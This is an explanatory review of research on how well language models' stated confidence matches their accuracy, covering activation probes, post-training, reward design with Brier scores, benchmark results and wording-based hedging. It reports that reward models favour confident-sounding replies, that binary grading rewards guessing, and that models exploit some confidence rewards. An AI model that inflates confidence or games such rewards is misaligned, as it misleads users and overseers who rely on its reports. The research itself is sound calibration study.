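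A second probe predicted the percentage the model stated. Each probe corresponds to a direction among the activations, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). The similarity between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result means that stated confidence has little to do with the accuracy signal, and no special mechanism is needed to explain the separation.

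The prompt also affected the similarity between the directions for confidence and accuracy found by comparing high and low cases. The similarity was slight, up to 0.26, when the model only rated its chance of solving a problem. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to rate its chance and solve the problem in one reply. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading, because their combined prompt asked for the rating before the model had written any reasoning.

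They also used the probe to correct the models' stated confidence, by changing the activations until the stated percentage matched the probe's estimate. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.35 to 0.03 in Mistral 7B and from 0.36 to 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures use the average of 50 ratings for each question, which is much steadier than the single rating a user would see.

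Other results agree only in part. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.55 for the percentages Gemma 3 4B stated and 0.81 for a probe of its activations at the end of the answer. But when Kumaran and colleagues probed the larger Gemma just before it answered their multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was only 0.59, about the same as for token probability. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". That fits the results for several small models on the questions tested, but on hard factual questions the activations may contain little information about whether the answer is correct.

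### What post-training does

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, favors accurate token probabilities, because the model does best when they match how often each continuation occurs. Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that these probabilities could be well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using examples of good replies and rewards for replies that people prefer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model was less well calibrated after this stage than before it.

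In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from the token probabilities of all four options.

| Model | ECE before post-training | ECE after, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 |
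| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Researchers also ran the post-trained models without the chat format to separate its effect from that of training. Training and the format together raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 15.8 points on average, with training accounting for 13.1 points and the format for the rest. Together they also raised accuracy by nearly 5 points. The increase in ECE varied widely between models, so it probably depends on how each company does its post-training.

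The good calibration of the original models didn't extend to the percentages they stated, and post-training made those percentages worse. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each option, the average ECE over the six models was about 0.39 before post-training and 0.61 after.

### Higher confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question and a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They kept the wording identical but placed the answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation or in the user's.

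The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, stating percentages that were 18 points higher on average. The difference was almost 27 points when they chose from seven verbal levels between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers (the paper's summary gives the difference as "up to 26%"). Models differed widely. The gap in stated percentages was under 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for verbal levels.

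The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation than when it appeared in the user's. Assistants are often said to flatter users by agreeing with them, but that would have produced the opposite result. The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. That could be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but in this experiment the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's part in turn. Only one option could be right, yet the models' confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. The totals were still 135% to 243% when the options were in the user's part.

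This suggests a remedy that anyone can try, which is to paste the assistant's answer into a new message as if someone else had written it and ask how likely it is to be right. In the MMLU experiment, this reduced ECE by 18 points for percentages and 26 for verbal levels. However, three quarters of the answers in that experiment were wrong by design, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. On maths problems and questions without options, the effect was smaller, reducing ECE for stated percentages by 6 to 15 points on average. Lowering the percentages also doesn't by itself separate right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers found that confidence generally had little connection with correctness.

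### Rewards for sounding sure

In the usual form of post-training from human preferences, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. Developers then train the assistant to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model gives confident replies higher scores regardless of their accuracy, the assistant will learn to sound confident.

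Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor replies that state high confidence. They took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2". When two copies of the same reply differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, even if the reply was the worse one of its original pair. They also scored the worse reply above the better one much more often when the worse reply had a high number and the better one had a low number. In the two families of assistants the study examined, stated confidence was spread widely before preference training and bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

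It is less clear how reward models acquire the bias. Human raters are an obvious possible source, since people without feedback follow confident advisers more closely, and a rater who can't check a reply is in a similar position. But Leng and colleagues tested reward models, not raters. They also note that the data used to train reward models seldom contain explicit confidence scores. A preference for "Confidence: 9" must therefore have come from something more general, such as a bias toward assured prose or high numbers.

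Their remedies change the reward. One trains the reward model to prefer a high number on good replies and a low number on bad ones. The other removes the confidence score $s$ (between 0 and 1) from the reply, gets a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and adjusts it:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores. High confidence now increases the reward for a better-than-average reply and reduces it for a worse one. Both methods lowered ECE in two small models without much effect on accuracy. Retraining the reward model lowered ECE by about 6 points on school maths problems in Llama 3 8B. But the percentages can only become as reliable as the reward model's scoring of replies.

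### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading against a known answer avoids the reward model's bias toward confident answers, but it can encourage guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes this argument.

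A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > k/(1+k)$. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3 points, more than 75%. At 20%, a guess would now lose 0.6 points on average with the smaller penalty.

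Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that most training of reasoning models uses the version without a penalty, which rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-grounded answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. When they then asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage, its ECE was 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% every time. The reward ignored confidence, so training gave the model no incentive to state anything lower.

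### Making honest confidence pay

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring percentages under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one example. Damani and colleagues subtracted it from the ordinary reward for a right answer. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

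A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one loses $q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

In the last form, the model can't change $p^2$ by altering its percentage, and it loses $(q-p)^2$ unless $q$ equals $p$. Its average score is therefore highest when it states the actual chance that its answer is right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, stating 90% scores 0.27 and stating 100% scores 0.20. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

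The second property disappears without the reward for right answers. Under the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score of 0, while an answer with an honest 60% confidence loses 0.24 on average. Adding the reward for right answers doesn't restore the property for every scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalises uncertainty so heavily that an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right expects a total of about −0.19, so the absurd answer still scores higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models trained on practical datasets do exploit confidence rewards that allow it.

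A fixed penalty for guessing trains a model when to decline, but only for one level of risk. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward over all levels of risk. If each level is equally likely, the result is the reward Damani and colleagues used. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score without trial-and-error training, by adjusting the probabilities a model gives to the possible confidence values. In *RL-ARC* (2026), the model states its confidence in both its reasoning and its final answer.

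### Whether the training carries over to new tasks

Damani and colleagues tested their HotpotQA models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, maths and science.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
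| Same reward minus Brier score | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than 1 point, and accuracy on the new tasks was about 2 points higher than with the ordinary reward. The model separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well on the new tasks, but its calibration was much worse. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy there was 21 points, which is still large, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A model trained on maths generalised less well. Its AUROC fell from 0.67 on maths to 0.60 on other tasks, and its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

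The training also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a percentage. This helped, but the reward mattered more. Without the written analysis, the model trained with the Brier score had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on new tasks. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on new tasks.

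This kind of reward doesn't always improve AUROC. Wang, Luo and colleagues used it and improved calibration but not AUROC. A model earns more reward if it states higher confidence in answers that are more likely to be right, but it can get much of the reward by stating its average accuracy every time, and training may not move it beyond that.

Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, converted the number of right answers into a percentage, and trained the model to state that percentage after a single attempt. The preregistered version failed, with AUROC falling from 0.55 to 0.51. To avoid training on wrong answers, he had kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right. This left almost only examples of high confidence, so the model never learned when to state low confidence.

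After the failure, he put back the questions the model usually got wrong, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. A control model, trained on the same percentages in random order, stayed at chance. The successful model almost always stated 5% or 95% confidence, and was right on 22% of the answers it marked 5% and 77% of those it marked 95%. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%. The failed version's accuracy had fallen just as much without those questions in its training, so training on wrong answers doesn't explain the drop. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

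## How closely stated percentages match accuracy

When users ask an assistant how sure it is, it usually gives a high number, and on average the number is too high. In a preregistered study, with the plan recorded before the results were collected, Michael and colleagues gave 11 models from five companies six sets of questions and had them state the probability, from 0 to 1, that each answer was right. Averaged across the question sets, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Averaging the study's detailed results over all the questions gives about 81% and 72%, the same gap of 9 points.

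The average conceals errors in opposite directions. These are the means over the 11 models for each set:

| Questions | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading passages | 82% | 94% |
| Science | 91% | 96% |
| Life expectancy | 61% | 53% |
| True-or-false general knowledge | 92% | 82% |
| Judging ready-made answers, half of them false | 69% | 52% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 84% | 59% |

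The models were underconfident by 12 percentage points on the reading passages and overconfident by 25 on the logic puzzles, which come from the entrance test for American law schools. The row for ready-made answers differs from the others because its 52% is just the share of those answers that were true. The prompt also presented each of them as the model's own earlier answer, which may have raised the stated percentages, because models are much more confident in answers that appear to be theirs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, and OpenAI's o3 gave them 54%.

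The logic puzzles divided the models sharply. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 solved at least 95% of them. The other seven models solved between 29% and 45%, yet stated between 64% and 90%. Llama 3.1 70B stated 90% and was right on 38% of the puzzles, while o3 stated 82% and was right on 97%, so anyone choosing between those two by their percentages would have chosen the wrong one. (Only 86 of the original 230 puzzles are in these figures, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format.)

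### A test with known probabilities

Those sets differ in more than difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. A typical question gives an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The task ranges from very hard with a 1-year margin to easy with a 20-year margin.

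Nobody has to find out when a real person died, because official US life tables give the chance that a guess will be close enough. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$, it is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person survives from the given age to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. Researchers can therefore compare each stated percentage with a true probability, where an ordinary quiz would give them only a right or wrong answer.

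With the 1-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average but were right 9.6% of the time. With the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% and were right 92.0% of the time. This pattern is known as the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence on hard questions shrinks or turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists first described it in people in the 1970s.

The best possible guess would fall within the margin 56.8% of the time on average, and all but one of the models came close, at between 53% and 55%. The models differed much more in the confidence they stated. Michael and colleagues summarised this with a coefficient for how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. The coefficient is 0 if a model's confidence falls in step with its accuracy, and 1 if its confidence stays the same, so that each point of lost accuracy becomes a point of overconfidence.

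| Model | Stated confidence | True probability | Hard-easy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 80% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72% | 54% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 54% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 54% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 54% | 0.05 |

Claude Haiku 3 gave about the same percentage whether its answer had to be within 1 year or 20 years of the correct one. Stated confidence matched the true probability much more closely in the five models sold as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The correlation between the two averaged 0.94 for those models, compared with 0.48 for the other six.

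Some of that advantage may come from memory of the life tables, but memory can't explain all of it. Michael and colleagues used a language model to check answers for signs that they drew on the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the lowest coefficients. But it found such evidence in only one of the 751 answers it checked from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, which still had a coefficient of 0.18 and an ECE of 0.04.

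### Why a noisy signal produces the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, and a small example shows how that works. Suppose half of a set of questions are easy for a model, which gets 80% of them right, and half are hard, with 20% right. The model has only a rough sense of which are which, and places each question in the correct half 75% of the time. Among the questions that seem easy to it, three quarters really are, so its accuracy on them is

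$$0.75 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 65\%.$$

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions, gets 20% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones right, and judges a question's difficulty correctly 75% of the time. Its accuracy is then 35% on questions that seem hard to it and 65% on those that seem easy, so it is perfectly calibrated if it states those percentages. When the same answers are sorted by actual difficulty, however, its mean confidence on the hard questions is $0.75 \times 35\% + 0.25 \times 65\%$, or 42.5%, against an accuracy of 20%. On the easy ones, it is 57.5% against 80%. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, called the hard-easy effect, appears even though every percentage the model gave was justified by what it could tell about the question.

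So the effect alone doesn't prove that a model's percentages are wrong. It doesn't harm a user who asks a mixture of easy and hard questions, but a specialist who asks only hard ones will see an average confidence of 42.5% where 20% would be right.

Noise is a less convincing explanation of the LifeEval results, because the question states the margin and 1 year is plainly narrower than 20. The models without extended reasoning had an average ECE of 0.15, which perfectly calibrated confidence would not produce. It seems more likely that they started from a habitual figure and adjusted it too little. Between the hardest and easiest versions, accuracy rose by 82 points and stated confidence by only 46. On a straight line through those two results, confidence would equal accuracy at about 66%, with overconfidence below that and underconfidence above.

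### Accuracy changes more than the stated percentage

Tao and colleagues compared percentages, token probabilities and wording as measures of confidence in 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters (weights). They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. In a single reply, each model gave a short explanation, an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Larger models generally gave better-calibrated percentages, for example within the Qwen3 family. Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off.

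| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, reasoning on | ECE, reasoning on | AUROC, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 42% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 1.7B | 40% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 4B | 53% | 0.37 | 0.69 | 77% | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 8B | 59% | 0.32 | 0.71 | 84% | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 14B | 63% | 0.27 | 0.70 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 32B | 70% | 0.23 | 0.69 | 84% | 0.10 | 0.73 |

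When a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the mean confidence. (If the model is underconfident at some levels, the sum is an upper limit on mean confidence.) With reasoning off, the sum is between 90% and 93% for all six models. Accuracy nearly tripled from the smallest model to the largest, while mean confidence seems to have hardly changed. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from accuracy rising towards a level of confidence that was already present in the smallest model. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how close mean confidence is to accuracy, stopped improving at 8 billion parameters.

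Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a similar level in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, the models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated percentages were 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, is also among Tao and colleagues' 80. It got 51% right when Tao and colleagues required a brief written explanation before the answer, and 26% when Karmakar and Chatterjee mostly asked for the answer alone. By the same sum, its mean confidence was about 90% in Tao and colleagues' study and 93% in Karmakar and Chatterjee's. The studies differ in other ways, including how they read and scored the answers, but the model's confidence should have been much lower when its accuracy was half as high, and it was not.

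Karmakar and Chatterjee also tested four easier sets of questions, where the stated percentages were often about as well calibrated as the token probabilities. A model that gives nearly the same high percentage every time would produce this result, because that percentage looks well calibrated wherever the model is right about nine times in ten.

The fixed level differs between models, which is one reason why a more accurate model can have worse percentages. GPT-4.1 got 79% of the MMLU-Pro questions right and Grok-3-beta 77%, but GPT-4.1's ECE was 0.18 and Grok-3-beta's was 0.08. Mean confidence comes to about 97% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for Grok-3-beta. Grok-3-beta was also slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.79 against 0.75). Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning is a more extreme case, with 92% accuracy and an AUROC of only 0.58. Its accuracy may be overstated, because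 Tao and colleagues left out replies they couldn't read, 17% on average over all models, and reasoning models sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer. Even so, Tao and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy is no guide to the quality of a model's confidence holds for comparisons between strong models. Across the whole range of sizes, the most accurate models usually had the lowest ECE.

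Of the three signals, wording did best on average, ahead of percentages and token probabilities. This is weaker evidence for ordinary wording than it seems, because the prompt told the models to hedge precisely when uncertain, an instruction few users give, and the language model that scored the wording treated garbled replies as uncertain. Small models give many garbled replies, and those are often wrong, so Qwen3 0.6B had an AUROC of 0.76 for wording, better than the 32B model's 0.71, although the smaller model's percentages were close to useless.

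### A model that scored below chance

A model that states nearly the same percentage every time also looks very overconfident if it is often wrong. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, compare this overconfidence with the finding that people who are poor at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four standard sets and asked for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

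| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.27 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.73 |

The claim that the least competent models are the most overconfident is based almost entirely on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Among the other three models, the most accurate isn't the best calibrated.

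Kimi K2's accuracy is also hard to believe. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. A model that knew nothing and guessed at random would score about 25%, and with 1,500 questions, luck can't explain the difference. Most likely, the scoring program failed to read most of the answers, or misread them, and counted them as wrong. Ghosh and Panday don't report how many replies the program could read. All four models were also limited to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and a model that reached the limit may have given no answer.

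Some of the reported spreads in confidence are also impossible. On a scale from 0 to 100, numbers with a mean of $\mu$ can't have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) above $\sqrt{\mu(100-\mu)}$. The limit is 34.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the paper reports 41.0 and 16.1, respectively. Either the calculation went wrong or some recorded values were outside the scale, as would happen if the program picked up the wrong number from a reply. Ghosh and Panday take the wide spread of Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to difficulty, so the error affects more than the Kimi K2 results.

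Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step on a four-option science test and give the answer on the last line, but their scoring program looked for it at the beginning. Average measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, and four of the five models scored below chance. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised accuracy to 76%, and a second fix raised it to 81%. Under the faulty scoring, any model that gave high confidence percentages would have appeared very overconfident.

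Kimi K2 may still have been poorly calibrated, and formatting may not account for all of its 23.3%. Rescoring the original replies would resolve both questions. Until someone does that, the result is poor evidence about Kimi K2, and the other three models are too few to show a Dunning-Kruger effect.

### Models judging their own performance

Models also have trouble judging their performance on a whole task, as opposed to a single answer. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots with people on five tasks: predicting American football games, predicting Oscar winners, identifying sketches, answering trivia questions, and answering questions about life at a university. The chatbots' confidence judgments were about as accurate as people's, or slightly better, and both groups tended to be overconfident. The clearest difference was that people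 who had done worse than they expected lowered their estimates afterwards, while the chatbots, especially ChatGPT and Gemini, often didn't. Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got about 14 right.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured overconfidence without needing right answers. They had ten models debate policy questions in pairs, over three rounds. After each speech, both models privately stated their chance of winning. Each debate has one winner and one loser, so the stated chances should average 50% across all debaters.

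| Debate | After the opening speech | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 73% | 83% |
| Between two copies of one model | 64% | 75% |
| Between two copies, told that each has a 50% chance | 50% | 57% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended by stating at least a 75% chance of winning. Confidence also rose from round to round, even as the opponent's arguments accumulated. The debate design may explain part of the rise. When a model stated its chances, it could read its own latest speech but not its opponent's speech from the same round, so it always had one more argument on its own side to consider. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the reply it hadn't yet seen. The models had also just spent a speech arguing that they were right, and they may have still been arguing their side when they stated their chances.

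Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of human college debaters who put their chances of winning at 65% on average, so people are also optimistic about their own case, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. Telling two copies of a model that their chances were equal brought their average opening estimate to exactly 50%, which suggests that the number depended heavily on what the prompt said about the odds.

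### Whether a higher percentage means a better answer

The evidence on whether right answers get higher percentages than wrong ones conflicts more than the evidence on calibration.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports the best result. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 open-ended trivia questions and had each model state a confidence with its answer. After they removed one disputed question, AUROC was 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. ECE was low, at 0.03 and 0.05 respectively. By contrast, the percentages stated by Tao and colleagues' 80 models had AUROCs from about 0.5 to 0.8, and Kim and Kang got an average of 0.70 from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

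Meyer and colleagues' figures are fragile, as they acknowledge, because the two models made only nine and eight mistakes. If DeepSeek Flash had made one more mistake, with higher confidence than in any of its right answers, its AUROC would have dropped from 0.956 to 0.86. The researchers hand-checked every answer the program had marked wrong, and found that four of DeepSeek Flash's and three of Claude Sonnet 5's were right. A right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so correcting these improved the results. But they didn't check the answers marked right in the same way, and any wrong answers among them would still make the models look better than they are.

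Even allowing for this, the gap between 0.95 and 0.70 is large, and model size probably explains some of it. In Tao and colleagues' results, the smallest models were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.51 for Gemma 3 1B and 0.53 for Qwen3 0.6B, while most of the large commercial models scored between 0.7 and 0.8. The best of the small models could hardly have scored much higher, since nearly all the percentages they gave were close to the top of the scale.

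AUROC compares right and wrong answers from the whole set, so a model can do well simply by giving lower percentages on harder questions, even if it can't tell whether a particular answer is right. This strategy suits trivia, where the questions range from famous capitals to forgotten boxers and an obscure name may be enough to lower the percentage. The strategy fails when all the questions are about equally hard.

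Kim and Kang kept the question the same and had models rate their confidence in either the correct answer or a plausible wrong answer given by another model. The correct answer got only 5.6 percentage points more on average. It got the higher percentage in 32% of the pairs, the same percentage in 46% and a lower one in 22%. Counting ties as half, this gives an AUROC of 0.55. Absurd answers taken from other questions got 18% confidence on average, so the models could recognise nonsense, but they had little ability to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

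This would also explain why the format of the question matters. Multiple-choice tests include wrong options chosen to look right, and a model that picks one is making the kind of mistake its stated percentage is least likely to reveal. On open questions, its mistakes are more often about subjects it knows little about. The subject may matter too. Tao and colleagues found that AUROC was over 10% higher for maths, physics, biology and health than for law, philosophy, history and psychology, perhaps because faulty reasoning leaves more signs than a misremembered fact.

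Agreement among repeated answers is a common alternative to asking for a percentage, but it has the same weakness when a model is consistently mistaken. Meyer and colleagues asked two models each question three more times and counted how often they repeated their answers. Agreement had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79, well below those for the percentages. In four of DeepSeek Flash's nine mistakes and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight, all three repeats matched the wrong answer. Tao and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen3 32B on MMLU-Pro, where agreement among ten repeats had an AUROC of 0.82 and the percentage had 0.69. Ten repeats give a finer measure than three, but the two models Meyer and colleagues tested also gave much better percentages than Qwen3 did.

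### How the number depends on how users ask for it

A model's stated percentage is harder to trust if it changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues tested for such changes by keeping the questions and answers fixed and varying how they asked for the model's confidence. One version asked for the probability of being right, from 0 to 100, and another asked for the probability of being wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 100%. The percentages moved by 4 to 8 points on average. If a user accepted only answers rated at 80% or more, the rewording alone would have changed the decision on 4% to 9% of the answers.

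The timing of the confidence estimate matters more. DeepSeek Flash was well calibrated when it stated its confidence along with its answer. When the researchers showed it the answer afterwards and asked how likely it was to be true, it stated 78% on average, although 91% of the answers were right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.13. Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. So asking "are you sure?" afterwards may not produce the confidence figure the model would have given with its answer.

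The confidence a model states can depend as much on how an answer is written as on whether it is correct. TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, lists several acceptable forms of each answer. Kim and Kang gave models two correct forms of the same answer. When the models' percentages for the two differed, the standard form scored 15 points higher than the alternative. That gap is nearly three times the gap between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The standard form was also much closer to what the models wrote themselves, so the percentage may partly reflect how familiar an answer looks.

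Asking for a probability for every option may also change the result. Michael and colleagues did this for the science questions and reading passages, where the models were underconfident, but asked for a single number on the true-or-false questions, where the models were overconfident. Dividing 100% among four options might lead a model to give some probability to the three it doesn't choose. But the format doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence, because the models were most overconfident on the logic puzzles, which also used it.

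Some prompts rarely produce a usable number. With one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's five versions of the question, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence in less than 1% of its replies on two of the sets, although it usually gave one with the other versions. The numbers models do give tend to be round. On LifeEval, 91% of the percentages from models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5, as were 61% of those from reasoning models. A model that states 90% for one answer and 85% for another may therefore be no more confident in the first.

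Whether percentages look better or worse than token probabilities can depend on how researchers measure confidence. Michael and colleagues found that percentages were usually slightly better calibrated in the three models where they could compare the two. For Kim and Kang's five models, the better signal depended on which prompt they put before the answer when measuring its token probability. When they used only the question, the percentages were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.57 for the token probabilities. When they used the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the token probabilities were better, at 0.76. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt clearly reversed which signal had the lower ECE.

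## How closely the wording of ordinary answers matches accuracy

Most users see only the wording of an answer, so a model with well-calibrated percentages can still mislead them. It may answer without hedging and say it is 60% sure only if asked. Tao and colleagues found that wording matched accuracy better than percentages did, but their prompt told the models to hedge when uncertain.

### Turning words into a score

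Researchers first sort answers by their epistemic markers, usually into those with strong markers ("definitely"), those with hedges ("might") and plain statements. Some then count how often each group is wrong, while others score how confident each claim sounds. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) defined a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give that it is true after seeing only the question and the response. They had a language model estimate this probability, then compared its scores with a survey in which people had assigned probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely".

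Researchers can compare decisiveness with correctness or with the model's own uncertainty. To estimate that uncertainty, Yona and colleagues had the model answer each question 20 more times. Its confidence in a claim was the share of new answers that didn't contradict it. A response with $N$ claims is faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's confidence in it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{dec}_n - \text{conf}_n\bigr|$$

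A faithful answer can still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong date all 20 times, stating that date without hedging earns a perfect faithfulness score of 1. DeepSeek Flash was similarly consistent in some of its trivia mistakes.

Both comparisons depend on how people read the words. Suppose the answers an assistant marks "likely" are right 75% of the time. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% will trust them too little, and one who takes it to mean 90% will trust them too much, so no single calibration figure is right for both. Raters can disagree even with only three levels to choose from. Sadi and colleagues' two raters started with a kappa of 0.50 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). After rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, they reached 1.0. This shows that they had learned to apply the definitions in the same way, but ordinary readers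 have never seen those definitions.

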